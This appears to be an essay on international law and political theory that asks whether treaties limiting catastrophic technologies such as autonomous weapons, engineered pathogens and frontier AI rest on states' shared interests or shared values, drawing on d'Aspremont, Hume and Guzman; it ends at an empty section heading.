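# Shared interests and shared values as grounds for treaties on emerging technologies

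## What it means to ground a treaty in interests or in values

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Governments have used treaties to limit nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and scholars have long disagreed about whether such agreements rest on shared interests or shared values. Either can lead to the same text. For example, two rival powers might ban weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision because each fears an accident on the other side. A faulty system could fire across the border, the other state could fire back, and neither government might be able to stop what follows. The two powers don't have to trust or admire each other to want the ban. Another group of states might adopt an identical ban because they hold that letting a machine decide whether a person dies violates human dignity.

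If engineers made the weapons reliable, the rivals would lose most of their reason for the ban, but the states that object on grounds of dignity would keep theirs. However, a government that does not accept the dignity argument has no reason to join because of it, while governments can fear a stray missile without agreeing on moral questions.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980, sets out the basic rules. Its Article 2 defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever name the parties give it. The choice between "convention", "protocol", "charter" and "agreement" is therefore mostly a matter of habit. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, it matters more that the parties intend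 to create legal rights and duties. If two governments sign a document full of promises without intending to bind themselves, they have no legal duty to keep those promises.

Consent usually comes in stages. Negotiators settle a text, which an international conference can adopt by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting. Adoption does not bind any state to the treaty. Representatives then sign. For some treaties, mostly routine ones between two states, signature completes the process. For more important ones, a state must also ratify the treaty by formally declaring that it accepts it as binding. The time between signature and ratification lets a government win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires. Until it ratifies, a signatory does not have to carry out the treaty, but according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary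 Terms*, it must in good faith refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It can end this duty by making clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that missed the signing can usually accede later, with the same legal effect as ratification.

Treaties with many parties commonly take effect only after a fixed number of states have consented, and some also require certain kinds of states to be among them. This second condition matters for dangerous technologies because drafters can use it to delay a treaty until the states that possess the technology have joined. But if the clause requires all of those states to join, any one of them can block the treaty from taking effect.

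Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26 of the Vienna Convention) and may not use their domestic law to justify failing to do so (Article 27). States outside the treaty have no obligations under it without their consent (Article 34), so a ban on autonomous weapons between two rivals does not bind a third power that builds them and refuses to sign.

Customary international law, unlike a treaty, can bind states that have not consented to it. The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, describes custom as "general practice accepted as law". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* distinguishes this acceptance from consent. The Court regularly finds that a customary rule exists without specific evidence that the states in question consented to it, and custom binds newly independent states,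 which never had a chance to agree. A treaty rule can also become custom and so bind states that never joined the treaty, a possibility that Article 38 of the Vienna Convention leaves open. But custom depends on practice, and there may be very little practice where only a handful of states possess a technology.

Many international texts are not binding. States often choose the title "declaration" because they want to announce aspirations without taking on duties, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which the United Nations Treaty Collection cites as an example. But a declaration can also be a treaty, as the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when it was adopted in 1948, but its provisions acquired legal weight through custom.

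### Three meanings of "ground"

A claim that interests or values "ground" a treaty can be about why states made the rule, why the rule obliges them, or why they comply with it, and these reasons can differ. The two rivals made their ban because they feared accidents. The ban obliges them because they consented to it and the law requires parties to perform their treaties, so a party that stops being afraid is still bound for as long as it remains a party. They may comply for yet another reason, perhaps because the generals have rewritten their manuals and retrained their officers, or because the government would lose a trade deal unrelated to weapons if it broke the ban.

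Under the law of treaties, a state's reasons for joining are largely irrelevant. The Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty does not depend on motive, and its preamble refers to cooperation among nations "whatever their constitutional and social systems". But the reasons that states write into a treaty can change what it later requires of them, because Article 31 requires lawyers to read a treaty in the light of its object and purpose and to consult its preamble as part of the context. Suppose that a new weapon chooses its own targets but gives a human operator two seconds to cancel the attack, and the parties dispute whether their ban covers it. If the preamble refers to preventing accidental war, they will argue about whether two seconds is enough to catch a malfunction, whereas a preamble about human dignity will lead them to argue about whether a person has really made the decision.

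International obligations are usually said to rest on consent. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called consent, alongside sovereignty, "the very basis of international law". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this as a poor description of international law as a whole. Custom does not fit it well, and neither do the UN Charter, which is generally understood not to let members leave unilaterally, and the norms of jus cogens, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart. These are good objections to a general theory, but they are much weaker against the consent account of an ordinary new treaty, where a state that has not agreed is not a party. Most proposals to limit a technology by treaty still face the practical problem of getting particular governments to agree.

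Compliance is a different difficulty, because international law has no central police force. The UN Security Council can adopt binding decisions and authorize force, but any of its five permanent members can veto these measures. States can also respond to a breach themselves, for example with sanctions, or exclude the offender from the benefits of cooperation, which the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call "outcasting". Still, the lawyer Louis Henkin judged in 1979 that nearly all states keep nearly all of their international obligations nearly all of the time.

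Henkin's famous remark proves less than it seems to. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, question whether the law itself causes states to comply, since a state may follow a rule simply because the prescribed behaviour suits it. A country that never wanted autonomous weapons will comply perfectly with a ban on them, so we can't learn from its record whether the ban constrains states.

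The discussion below separates the questions of why states make a treaty, why it obliges them, and why they observe it, because theories that look like rivals often answer different questions. One can consistently hold that states make most rules out of interest and that a few rules oblige them because of the values those rules protect. Similarly, states can make a treaty for moral reasons and observe it for other reasons.

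### Interests and values

The words "interest" and "value" also need defining. *On Interests and Values* (2019), a short post on Maastricht University's law faculty blog, is a helpful starting point. It describes an interest as always belonging to some actor who stands to gain from an outcome, and a value as a statement of what is good, which does not depend on anyone's gain. For example, a state has an interest in clean rivers if it stands to gain from them, but the claim that people ought not to suffer torture would hold even if no government benefited from it.

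A national interest is whatever a state's government believes is good for the state, such as its survival, autonomy or wealth. Governments can misjudge their interests, but they decide whether to sign a treaty based on what they believe those interests are. A common interest is an outcome that several states each prefer to what they would get without cooperating. Their reasons can differ, as when one rival fears an accidental war and the other fears the cost of an arms race. Jean d'Aspremont, an international lawyer, draws finer distinctions between interests.

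Some scholars define the term more strictly. Thin (2021) argues in *Community Interest and the International Public Legal Order* that a common interest must go beyond the individual interests of those who share it, and that a "mere coincidental lining up" does not qualify. She draws on cases from domestic politics. Land reform may serve the public even though it harms landowners, so the public's interest cannot be just what everyone's private interests have in common. The point is fair, but it concerns something that needs a separate name, because two rivals whose fears happen to coincide have enough to negotiate about even if they do not form any kind of public.

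A community interest is a concern that the law treats as belonging to all states together, usually because it embodies a value. *Beyond Bilateralism* (Thin, 2019) gives human dignity and the global environment as examples. *The International Law Commission and Community Interests* (Nolte, 2017) distinguishes community interest from self-interest by what a state may do with its rights. Self-interest, in this sense, is the freedom the law leaves a state to settle and pursue its own aims regardless of others, while a community interest concerns goods that oblige a state to take others into account when it uses its rights. For instance, a state that draws water from a river for its own people may have to consider the needs of the states downstream. Nolte also uses the term for smaller groups, such as the states along one river, but the wider community is the relevant one for global risks.

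Nolte adds that a community interest "does not fall from the sky". Somebody claims that a matter concerns everyone, other actors come to accept the claim through persuasion or pressure, and a treaty or custom may then give it legal form. He applies this even to scientifically proven threats, such as the extinction of a species. A danger to all of humanity is therefore not a community interest in law until states recognise it as one.

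A shared value is a standard that several states hold to be right for its own sake, whether or not it benefits them. This is a weaker notion than the Maastricht post's "objective good", but it is more useful for studying treaties. It is at least partly a question of fact whether particular governments believe human dignity is objectively good and would accept some disadvantage to uphold it. Answering that question doesn't require settling whether they are right, which is a matter for moral philosophy.

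In practice, interests and values are hard to separate. A treaty might oblige states to report disease outbreaks immediately to prevent a pandemic. Governments share an interest in early warning of infections that could reach their own populations. Many also hold that every human life counts equally, which is a value. But a government can have an interest in upholding that value, because its voters care about it or because it wants a good reputation abroad. An interest can also become a value. Officials who have reported outbreaks for decades because it was useful may come to see concealment as shameful, and so value reporting for its own sake. Nolte gives piracy and climate change as examples of a similar overlap, since protection against them is in the interest of each state and of the community.

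One way to distinguish the motives is to ask what a government would do if the benefit disappeared. If a disease could spread only in the tropics, and a northern government gained neither money nor reputation from the reporting system, it would keep paying for the system only if it was motivated by values rather than interests. Observers seldom see such a test, so most claims about why a state signed a treaty rest on inference. Official speeches are weak evidence because governments like to describe their interests in moral terms.

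It is better to keep the term "national interest" for benefits such as security and wealth, and to accept that many treaties rest on both interests and values. The Maastricht University post also refers to "moral" interests, such as an interest in justice. But if every value that a state cares about counts as an interest, then every treaty serves interests by definition, and saying that a treaty does so explains nothing.

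### Bull's international society

The best-known definition of a society of states includes both interests and values. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the international relations theorist Hedley Bull wrote that states form an international society once they are "conscious of certain common interests and common values", regard the same rules as binding on all of them, and take part in running joint institutions. Bull thought such a society could exist without a world government. Hakimi (2017) quotes his definition alongside several others in *Constructing an International Community*.

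Bull's definition does not specify how much a society needs of shared interests or of shared values, or whether a large amount of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Other writers emphasize one or the other. Lassa Oppenheim, in his treatise on international law, held that common interests, and the dealings between states that serve them, had united separate states into a community. Thomas Franck wrote in 1995 of shared moral imperatives and values. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017) credits Bull with seeing how competing interests and values hinder cooperation.

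Hakimi doubts that states need so much in common. In her view, disagreement can also hold a community together, because a government that makes a legal argument claims to speak for a group and so treats the group as real, even while quarrelling with its other members. This helps explain why bitter opponents stay in the same institutions. Her account is less useful to someone who wants a new binding rule, because a state can argue about a proposed treaty for years without consenting to it.

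### Why catastrophic technologies sharpen the question

For many treaties, it hardly matters in practice whether the ground is shared interests or shared values. If a few states stay out of an agreement on postal services, the others still get most of the benefit. Technologies that carry catastrophic risk (death or damage on a global scale, up to human extinction) are a harder case. An engineered pathogen that escapes from a laboratory in one country can kill people in countries that have banned such research. Those countries cannot protect themselves by regulating their own territory, and under the law of treaties they cannot impose a duty on the country with the laboratory.

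The number of signatures is a poor measure of a treaty's success when only a few states can build the technology it covers. If only three states can build a dangerous system, a treaty among those three could remove most of the danger, while a treaty among all the others would leave it roughly unchanged. The same reasoning applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to the extent that only a few states have the companies and computing power to build them.

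The states that hold such a technology may also disagree deeply about how to govern a country and what rights people have. A treaty based on a contested idea of human dignity may fail to win over a government whose consent it needs. That government may still fear a catastrophe as much as its rivals do, and this shared fear can persuade it to negotiate. But it will weigh the fear against the benefits it expects from the technology, and it may think its own engineers are careful enough to justify taking the risk.

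## How common interests produce international rules

Two governments that share little except a fear of the same accident can still agree on a rule. In *Contemporary International Rulemaking and the Public Character of International Law*, d'Aspremont (2006) argues that most international law comes about in roughly this way, when governments looking after their own states find that one rule suits them all. He was responding to colleagues who call international law "public" partly because it can serve international society as a whole. He agrees that it can, but thinks they overstate how often it does.

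One account sorts international rules by the kind of interest that led states to accept them. In this account, most rules come from the mutualization of interests, in which separate national interests converge. Some come from the "sub-global interest" of a limited group, such as the states of one continent. Others come from a "global interest", which belongs to international society as a whole.

The theory covers only the moment when a state consents, so it cannot predict whether states will keep a treaty. A government might ratify the Third Geneva Convention, on prisoners of war, because it sincerely believes the convention is good for the whole world. Years later, it might refuse to apply the convention to prisoners it has captured because doing so conflicts with a pressing national interest. The refusal would not show that the earlier belief was false.

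### Converging national interests

In d'Aspremont's account, a government normally tries to get the most for its own people, given what it thinks other states want and how much power each of them has. Sometimes it concludes that it can only do this through a rule that restricts its own freedom too. If other governments reach the same conclusion, they have the basis for a treaty, even if none of them cares how the others fare.

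He excludes coercion in the sense of Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by the unlawful threat or use of force. He does not exclude other kinds of pressure, so a weak state that signs because it fears losing its largest export market has presumably "converged" with the stronger one, even if it dislikes the terms.

Trade is his clearest example. In 1996 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, ruling on Japan's taxes on alcoholic drinks, described the organization's founding agreement as a bargain its members had made in pursuit of their own national interests. He does not think states sign trade agreements to make the world richer, though trade may also do that. He says much the same about post, aviation, shipping and telecommunications. A country that wants its letters delivered abroad needs foreign post offices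 to deliver them, and in return it delivers foreign letters at home.

Common interests also produce rules on pollution that crosses borders. Under the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, states accept limits on their own emissions and get some protection from their neighbours' emissions.

D'Aspremont also includes the rules that keep the international system running, such as diplomatic immunity and the law of treaties itself. One might object that these rules benefit everyone. In 1980, after Iran had failed to protect the American embassy staff in Tehran, the International Court of Justice called the law that Iran had broken vital to the security and well-being of the international community. He replies that the Court was talking about compliance, not about why states had made the rules. This is not very convincing, since the Court was explaining why the rules matter.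 His better reply is that a system can run smoothly and still be bad for international society, for example if immunity prevents the trial of officials who have committed atrocities. Each government may still want that immunity for its own leaders.

The idea of building a common interest out of separate ones is much older. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, wrote in 1780 that a community's interest is "the sum of the interest of the several members who compose it". D'Aspremont likens mutualization to this definition, but the two are only partly alike, because a sum can rise while one member loses. If a rule made three states gain 5 units each and a fourth lose 4, the sum would rise by 11. The rule would be in the community's interest by Bentham's definition, but the fourth state would have no reason to sign. All four interests would converge only if the other three compensated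 it, for example by giving it 5 units between them, which would leave them 10 ahead in total and the fourth state 1 ahead.

Two lawyers of the 1960s came closer to d'Aspremont's idea. Georg Schwarzenberger placed a "law of reciprocity" between the law the powerful impose and the law a community uses to coordinate its efforts. Like d'Aspremont, he thought states had built the law of communications and transport mainly for their own benefit. Wolfgang Friedmann separated an older law of coexistence, which mostly sets out what states must not do to one another, from a newer law of cooperation, under which they work together. He also thought a government could support international law out of "enlightened national interest", since supporting it might be the only way for its nation to survive.

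D'Aspremont criticizes both men for assuming that cooperation must rest on a global interest. Trade agreements are a good counterexample because they involve a great deal of cooperation but require no concern for the world.

### Why states limit their weapons

D'Aspremont puts most disarmament treaties in the same category as trade agreements, not among treaties that serve a global interest, even though a war between large powers can harm everyone.

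D'Aspremont begins with reciprocity. States usually give up a weapon only to the extent that others do. Gerald Fitzmaurice, who reported to the UN's International Law Commission on the law of treaties in the 1950s, called such duties "integral". Each party's performance depends on everyone else's, and if one party stops, the others lose their interest in continuing. D'Aspremont argues that this does not show the parties are acting selfishly. Classifying a duty as integral helps lawyers work out whose legal interests a breach has harmed, but does not explain why states accepted the duty. Reciprocity is not evidence of a global interest, but it is compatible with one. Two governments that sincerely wanted a safer world would also insist on reciprocity if disarming alone would leave them open to attack.

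He argues that a state agrees to limit its missiles mainly to limit the other side's, and also to spend less on its own. For example, two rivals with 1,000 missiles each might both prefer cutting to 500 each over racing to 2,000 each, because neither would become weaker relative to the other and both would save money. These interests are enough to explain why they signed, though they may also welcome a safer world. He adds that weapons can support peace, as they did under the Cold War policy of mutual assured destruction, when each side held back from attacking because it expected to be annihilated in return.

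D'Aspremont's claim is plausible, although he infers it from what a rational government would want and cites no records of negotiations. His list of motives is also too short because it omits the fear of accidental war. A government with this fear wants to survive, which is as much a national interest as saving money. Adding this motive would strengthen his case by explaining why self-interested states might limit weapons even when the savings are small.

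The 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines all concern weapons that states regard as excessively injurious or indiscriminate. He classes these treaties differently, as serving a global interest, because they protect individuals. He sees the rules on how states fight as a specialised part of human rights law, which is his main example of a global interest.

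Strategic interests alone explain limits on missiles better than limits on landmines. Limiting the number of missiles changes what one state can do to another, whereas a mine may kill a farmer ten years after the war has ended, when it no longer matters to either army. But the distinction is not always clear. A government whose soldiers might face poison gas has a selfish reason to ban it, and d'Aspremont concedes that neutral states and great powers may see different purposes in a rule about weapons used in combat.

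He treats nuclear treaties as mixed cases. Some governments may have supported the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop others from getting the bomb, and other governments because they thought it would help keep the peace. He says the same of the test bans of 1963 and 1996, although elsewhere in the paper he lists the 1996 ban, without qualification, among treaties that serve a global interest. This inconsistency suggests that it often makes more sense to ask why each party joined a treaty than to look for a single interest behind it.

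### Regional and global interests

The European Union is d'Aspremont's main example of a sub-global interest. Its members stayed strongly committed to their national interests, but he thinks they also developed a sense of what was good for the continent. He cites treaty preambles about ending Europe's division and "forging a common destiny". Other examples are the Organization of American States, the African Union, and treaties to protect the Rhine, the Danube and the Mediterranean.

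Preambles and official speeches are weak evidence of states' motives. The institutions states create and the obligations they accept are better evidence. States may create bodies that act independently of any one member, or a court that develops the law for the whole group. They may also accept obligations *erga omnes partes*, which give every party a legal interest in the others' performance, even if a breach does it no harm. Governments that only wanted a bargain would have less reason to accept these arrangements, although they might still want an independent court if they expected other parties to cheat.

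Human rights treaties are a strong example of rules based on a global interest. A government that promises not to torture its own citizens gains little when another government makes the same promise. The International Court of Justice made a similar point about the Genocide Convention in 1951. It said the parties "do not have any interests of their own" in the treaty, only a common interest in its purposes.

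D'Aspremont considers two self-interested reasons a state might join a human rights convention. The first is reputation, since a state that rejects the main conventions risks becoming a pariah. He accepts that this matters but doubts that it is enough, given how much the conventions restrict what a government may do. The second comes from Andrew Moravcsik, an American political scientist, who argued that governments join human rights regimes to bind their successors. The leaders of a fragile democracy, for example, might ratify a convention to constrain a future dictator. D'Aspremont sets this theory aside, remarking that it has remained isolated, but its unpopularity is a poor reason to dismiss it. If Moravcsik is right, some human rights treaties also rest on fairly ordinary interests.

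The environmental treaties are more doubtful examples of a global interest. D'Aspremont counts the treaties on the ozone layer, Antarctica, the deep seabed and climate change as serving one. He expects realists (theorists who explain world politics by power and self-interest) to object that each state merely wants to stop the others from claiming Antarctica's resources. He answers that states can recognise a global need and still refuse to commit unless others commit too.

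That is true, but the situation looks much like disarmament, where he thought states mainly wanted to restrain one another. By his own argument, we cannot use reciprocity to decide which description is right. He says we can infer the interest behind a rule from its content and from the policies of states when they adopted it, and that scholars' analyses sometimes help. For the climate treaties, he relies on the fact that all states recognise a global threat. But a state can recognise that threat and still care only about its own people. If every government fears floods on its own coast, their national interests converge, and we don't need a global interest to explain the treaty.

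He also argues that a treaty can serve a global interest even if only a few states join it. The United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1996 nuclear test ban and the landmines convention. He attributes this to unwillingness to accept the burdens of joining, not to a denial that the problems were global. His evidence is that states that refuse to join usually address the problem in another way, as the United States did with a moratorium on nuclear tests. But a state may also stop testing because it no longer needs to test. His claim becomes very hard to disprove if joining counts as evidence of a global interest and refusing does not count against it.

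### The "we" behind a global interest

D'Aspremont thinks a global interest exists only when states perceive it, not whenever some outcome would be good for all of them. To perceive it, they must think of themselves as a group, a "we", which mutualization does not require. Even the need for some kind of order, which almost any society has, is not a global interest until states see it as one. States that identify as a group still act rationally, but they count gains and losses for the group and not just for themselves.

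D'Aspremont thinks a global interest became possible only with the end of colonial rule. Nineteenth-century European lawyers divided the world into civilised and uncivilised nations, and international law allowed the former to rule the latter. The colonial powers said their civilising mission served the whole world, but d'Aspremont denies that a law used to subject peoples could serve a global society when so many of them were excluded from it. The principle of self-determination in the 1945 UN Charter began to change this, although the Cold War then held back the growth of a single society.

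This "we" may bring shared values back into an account meant to rest on interests. States hold a shared value for its own sake, and a state that seeks the group's welfare regardless of its own interest seems to come close to holding such a value.

D'Aspremont tries to separate identity from values. He borrows Hedley Bull's idea of an international society with three elementary goals: protection against violence, the security of agreements and the protection of property. He also rejects the idea that international law is a moral project. Separating identity from values works reasonably well for order. People in a lifeboat can think of themselves as a "we" and ration the water for their common good, even if they agree about nothing else.

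Common interests explain rules on justice and human rights less well. When a government tortures its own prisoners, foreign states may lose neither security nor trade. International society has an interest in stopping the torture only if its members already think torture is wrong. D'Aspremont more or less accepts this, since he says justice is an interest of international society precisely because states consider it to be one. He also leans towards the view that such a society needs some "cultural unity among its members", a phrase he takes from the theorist Martin Wight. Cultural unity between states would seem to include some shared values.

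The 2006 account therefore does include values, as facts about what governments believe. D'Aspremont can say that states made human rights law because they cared about human dignity, without claiming that dignity is objectively valuable or that the law gets its authority from it. But his theory explains trade and most disarmament much better than human rights, because for human rights it relies on moral convictions whose origin it doesn't explain.

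### The neo-Hobbesian version

In *The foundations of the international legal order* (2009), D'Aspremont defends a "neo Hobbesian" order based on individual and common interests rather than values. His main opponents are constitutionalists, who believe that the global legal order rests on a table of values similar to the objective standards of domestic law.

The label "neo Hobbesian" refers to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, whom people usually associate with a picture of states as self-interested rivals with no ruler above them. *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* calls the common "Hobbesian" picture a caricature that hides what he thought about international relations. The label is therefore safer to read as a name for d'Aspremont's position than as a description of Hobbes's.

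D'Aspremont accepts that his view leads to relativism and to endless discussion about what the public good is. He had already argued in 2006 that no one can satisfactorily define the global interest in the abstract. If global values were objective, a lawyer could in principle tell a government that it was wrong about the public good, but there seems to be no standard beyond what states want by which to correct it if the legal order rests on interests. This will frustrate anyone who hopes to condemn a reluctant state, but it matters less to a negotiator, who needs the state's signature rather than proof that it is mistaken. The relativism also has limits, since whether a pathogen would spread across a border is a question of fact, and a government that gets the answer wrong may badly misjudge its own interests.

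He also claims that any value-based account of the legal order has imperialistic and hegemonic overtones, and that international law can change more easily without them. He seems to have in mind the colonial history in his earlier paper. The Covenant of the League of Nations called the well-being of colonised peoples "a sacred trust of civilization" and put them under the "tutelage" of advanced nations, so some states used a supposedly universal standard to justify governing others. In a legal order based on interests, a state can say that a rule no longer suits it without admitting to being morally backward.

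D'Aspremont's warning about how states use the language of values is reasonable, but the problem may not be inherent in values. The powerful can also use the language of interests, as colonisers did when they appealed to the good of the whole world, and bargains tend to favour whoever has the most power. Opponents of colonial rule relied on self-determination, which is hard to describe as anything but a value and which, in d'Aspremont's own history, made a universal society of states possible. His argument supports the more limited conclusion that a government has some reason to be suspicious when a more powerful state asks it to accept a rule on moral grounds.

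In *Reinforcing the (neo-)Hobbesian representations of international law* (2010), d'Aspremont drew on a few Eastern European scholars to continue the argument against value-based views. Constitutionalists reply that existing legal practice makes little sense without global values. D'Aspremont does not have to claim that interests determine which rules count as law, and he has a separate theory on that question. Nicholson, in *New International Legal Positivism*, describes this theory as inspired by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

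### A more sceptical theory of interests

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner start from almost the same idea of the state in *The Limits of International Law* (2005), and d'Aspremont cites them when he describes how governments pursue their interests. But they apply the idea much more widely, to how states act after agreeing to a rule as well as to the agreement itself.

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that four patterns explain most of the behaviour that lawyers attribute to international law. States' interests may simply coincide, so that each would have done the same thing without a rule. States may need to coordinate, as drivers do when they choose a side of the road. They may cooperate because each gains from restraint as long as the other does the same. Or a strong state may coerce a weak one. If these patterns explain everything, the law itself has little or no influence on how states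 behave.

D'Aspremont leaves coercion out of mutualization and denies that states are inherently self-interested. He thinks calculations of interest under a given distribution of power cannot explain all of modern lawmaking, especially human rights law.

Critics who want to show that law constrains states usually point to behaviour. According to *Hobbes on the International Rule of Law*, they can cite cases in which a state complied with international law, seemingly against its interests. If a court orders a government to return a foreign ship that it would much rather keep, and the government complies, law seems to have overridden interest. Goldsmith and Posner could answer that the government wanted to protect its reputation, or its own ships, which others might seize.

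This kind of dispute is difficult to settle from examples alone. If we decide what a state's interests were only after seeing what it did, we can always find an interest that fits. The critics' reply works only where we have independent evidence of what the government wanted beforehand, such as internal records that show ministers weighing the drawbacks and obeying because the law required it.

Even a successful reply would not refute d'Aspremont, because it concerns compliance and his claim concerns consent.

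## The usefulness test for a proposed treaty

D'Aspremont's theory concerns the moment when a state consents, so it suggests a way to judge proposed treaties. Under this usefulness test, a proposed rule is a candidate for binding law if the states whose consent it needs would judge themselves better off with it than without it. For example, a ban on building the smallpox virus from scratch passes if every state able to build it would prefer to have the ban. If even one of those states would not, the ban fails, however many other governments support it.

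The usefulness test is a reconstruction from the interest-based literature. It also draws on the philosopher David Hume, who argued that how strongly a treaty binds states depends on how useful it is, and the law professor Andrew Guzman, who studied what happens when a rule benefits most states but not all. D'Aspremont does not state a test like this in his own summary of *The foundations of the international legal order*.

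A rule that passes the usefulness test is only a candidate for a treaty. Governments may still fail to settle the details, or may break the treaty later. The rule may also be bad for everyone else. Guzman's example is OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states, whose members gain from their agreement while most other states lose.

### Hume on treaties and promises

In 1740, Hume compared the promises of rulers with those of private people in *Of the laws of nations*, a short section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He thought both had to keep their word, and for the same reason. Without promises there could be no alliances, just as there could be no trade if people took goods without consent. A ruler who makes a treaty must expect some advantage from it, and that prospect gives him a reason to do his part.

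Hume then explained how this interest becomes a duty. People learn from experience that they cannot survive outside society, and that society cannot last if everyone does as they please, so they have an interest in following rules of justice. In time they also come to approve of conduct that keeps the peace and disapprove of conduct that disturbs it, and this feeling adds a moral duty to the interest. States also gain from dealing with one another, so the same process gives them a duty to keep treaties. But states need each other less than people do, because a nation can get by with little foreign contact. Hume concluded that this weaker interest creates a weaker duty, and that we should judge a minister who deceives a foreign government less harshly than a gentleman who breaks his word.

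Hume's evidence was that people already judge rulers by a more relaxed morality. He argued that if the duty to keep promises did not come from interest, we would not relax it where the interest is smaller. He declined to say how much weaker the duty is. Siitonen thinks Hume's claim about the relaxed morality of rulers is "far from refuted". Still, people may excuse their own rulers' lies because they profit from them, in which case their leniency is weak evidence of what rulers owe each other.

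Hume later wrote in *Of Political Society*, part of his second *Enquiry* (1751), that "the moral obligation holds proportion with the usefulness". He accepted that in an emergency a state may abandon a treaty that would do it considerable harm, whereas only extreme necessity excuses a private person for breaking a promise. Greater usefulness can also make the duty stronger. The Swiss cantons and the Dutch provinces benefited so much from their leagues that people regarded breaking the terms as at least as criminal as a private wrong. Such obligations don't require the parties to have good values, since Hume noted that even pirates need rules of fairness among themselves.

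Hume thought treaties bind nations less strongly than promises bind people because nations can survive without cooperating. This reason can fail for technologies that carry catastrophic risk. Suppose that an engineered pathogen could kill most people in every country and that only joint limits on research could prevent it. Nations could then no longer count on surviving alone, so by Hume's reasoning a treaty that imposed those limits should bind them about as strongly as promises bind people, or perhaps more.

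However, the duty depends on how much the treaty helps. Even when the danger is great, a treaty may help very little if a state able to make the pathogen stays out. High stakes can also make a treaty more dangerous to keep. A government that suspects its rival of secretly building a decisive weapon may be left defenceless if it keeps its word, and Hume allowed states to abandon treaties in this kind of emergency. His argument therefore supports a strong duty mainly where the parties can check on each other, or where one side's cheating would not leave the other defenceless.

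### When one state can block a useful rule

According to Krisch (2013), critics of the consent requirement in the 1990s objected mostly on moral grounds, and some wanted to weaken the principle of non-intervention in the name of human rights. Since about 2000 they have more often complained that requiring consent makes international law ineffective, or stops states from providing global public goods, such as a stable climate, which benefit everyone, including those who don't contribute.

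Guzman (2011), in *The Consent Problem in International Law*, develops the complaint about effectiveness. An agreement changes both the total benefit to states and how they share it. The postal union founded in 1874 caused little difficulty because nearly everyone gained, and it had 191 members when he wrote. Agreement on pollution is harder. Suppose one state's factories poison its neighbour's air, and both governments know that stricter controls would do the neighbour more good than they would cost the polluter. The polluter would still refuse, because it would pay for the controls while the neighbour got most of the clean air.

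Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose. The pollution controls are only a Kaldor-Hicks improvement. A consent requirement blocks many such changes, which Guzman calls the consent problem. The usefulness test has the same problem because it counts each state's judgement separately. Counting the benefit to the group instead would not help a negotiator, who would still need the polluter's signature.

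Guzman would rely less on consent. He points out that consent doesn't guarantee compliance, since North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and withdrew in 2003. A rule that states often break can still be worth having. The ban on war crimes, for example, is worthwhile if it prevents some of them. He wants states to give more weight to norms that come from international courts and organizations but are not strictly binding. Such norms might influence a state that has little to lose, but they seem much less likely to influence a great power that thinks its security depends on the technology, and the behaviour of such a power often matters most.

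Compensation can win the consent of a state that would otherwise lose from a treaty. A country can in theory pay a polluting neighbour to accept controls. States can also trade concessions on different subjects. Rich countries had failed for years to get poorer ones to accept strong protection for patents and copyrights. They secured it in the agreement known as TRIPs by adding the issue to the talks that created the World Trade Organization and offering better access to their markets in return.

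These deals become harder as the number of parties grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the original postwar trade agreement, while the World Trade Organization had 153 members when Guzman wrote, and its latest round of talks, begun in 2001, showed no sign of success. A treaty among the few states able to build a dangerous technology should be easier in this respect. But paying a state to stop a dangerous programme may tempt others to start one so they can be paid too. Rivals may also refuse to provide money that could be spent on weapons. Access to trade or to peaceful uses of the technology is often a better offer, because the other parties can withdraw it if the state cheats.

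### Better off than what, and in whose judgement

Guzman gives a less optimistic reading of TRIPs. The new trade organization was going to replace the old system, so poorer countries could not keep their existing terms. They could accept the patent rules or lose their place in world trade. On this reading, they preferred signing to refusing but may have been worse off than before the talks. Guzman reports that most of them would rather have done without the patent rules and that compliance has been a major problem.

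Whether a treaty passes the test can therefore depend on what "without it" means. To predict consent, we should compare the treaty with what each government expects to happen if it refuses. This comparison predicts signatures accurately, but it allows powerful states to make a treaty pass by making refusal more painful. To decide whether a treaty is worth proposing, we should compare it with the best alternative that states might accept. For example, a total ban on building dangerous viruses could be better than no rule but worse than a licensing system that lets vaccine researchers continue their work.

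Governments sign treaties based on the effects they expect, but a treaty's value depends on its actual effects. Guzman regards unanimous consent as the best evidence we can hope for that a rule will make the world better off. That is reasonable for postal services, where governments have plenty of experience. Hume also relied on experience, remarking that treaties would be a waste of parchment if people had not found them to have some influence. But no government can learn from experience of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Governments have to rely on forecasts and smaller accidents, so they may reject a rule that would have saved their people, or accept a burdensome one out of exaggerated fear.

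A government's interests may differ from its people's. Guzman concedes that if leaders do not pursue the public interest, their unanimous consent shows only that the rule is good for the leaders. A ruler might refuse limits on a surveillance technology even if most citizens would welcome those limits. International law generally accepts a government's word on what its country wants, and a test that predicts consent has to do the same.

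A government that counts only its own people also undervalues protection against a global disaster. Suppose a treaty lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. On average, that saves 5,000 lives in a country of 50 million people and 800,000 in a world of 8 billion, which is 160 times as many. Neither figure includes future generations, who would lose the most and have no government to sign for them. The usefulness test counts them only if they affect a present government's judgement of what is good for the state. A government may also care about them for their own sake, but it is then acting on a value.

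### Wilson's treaty for three technologies

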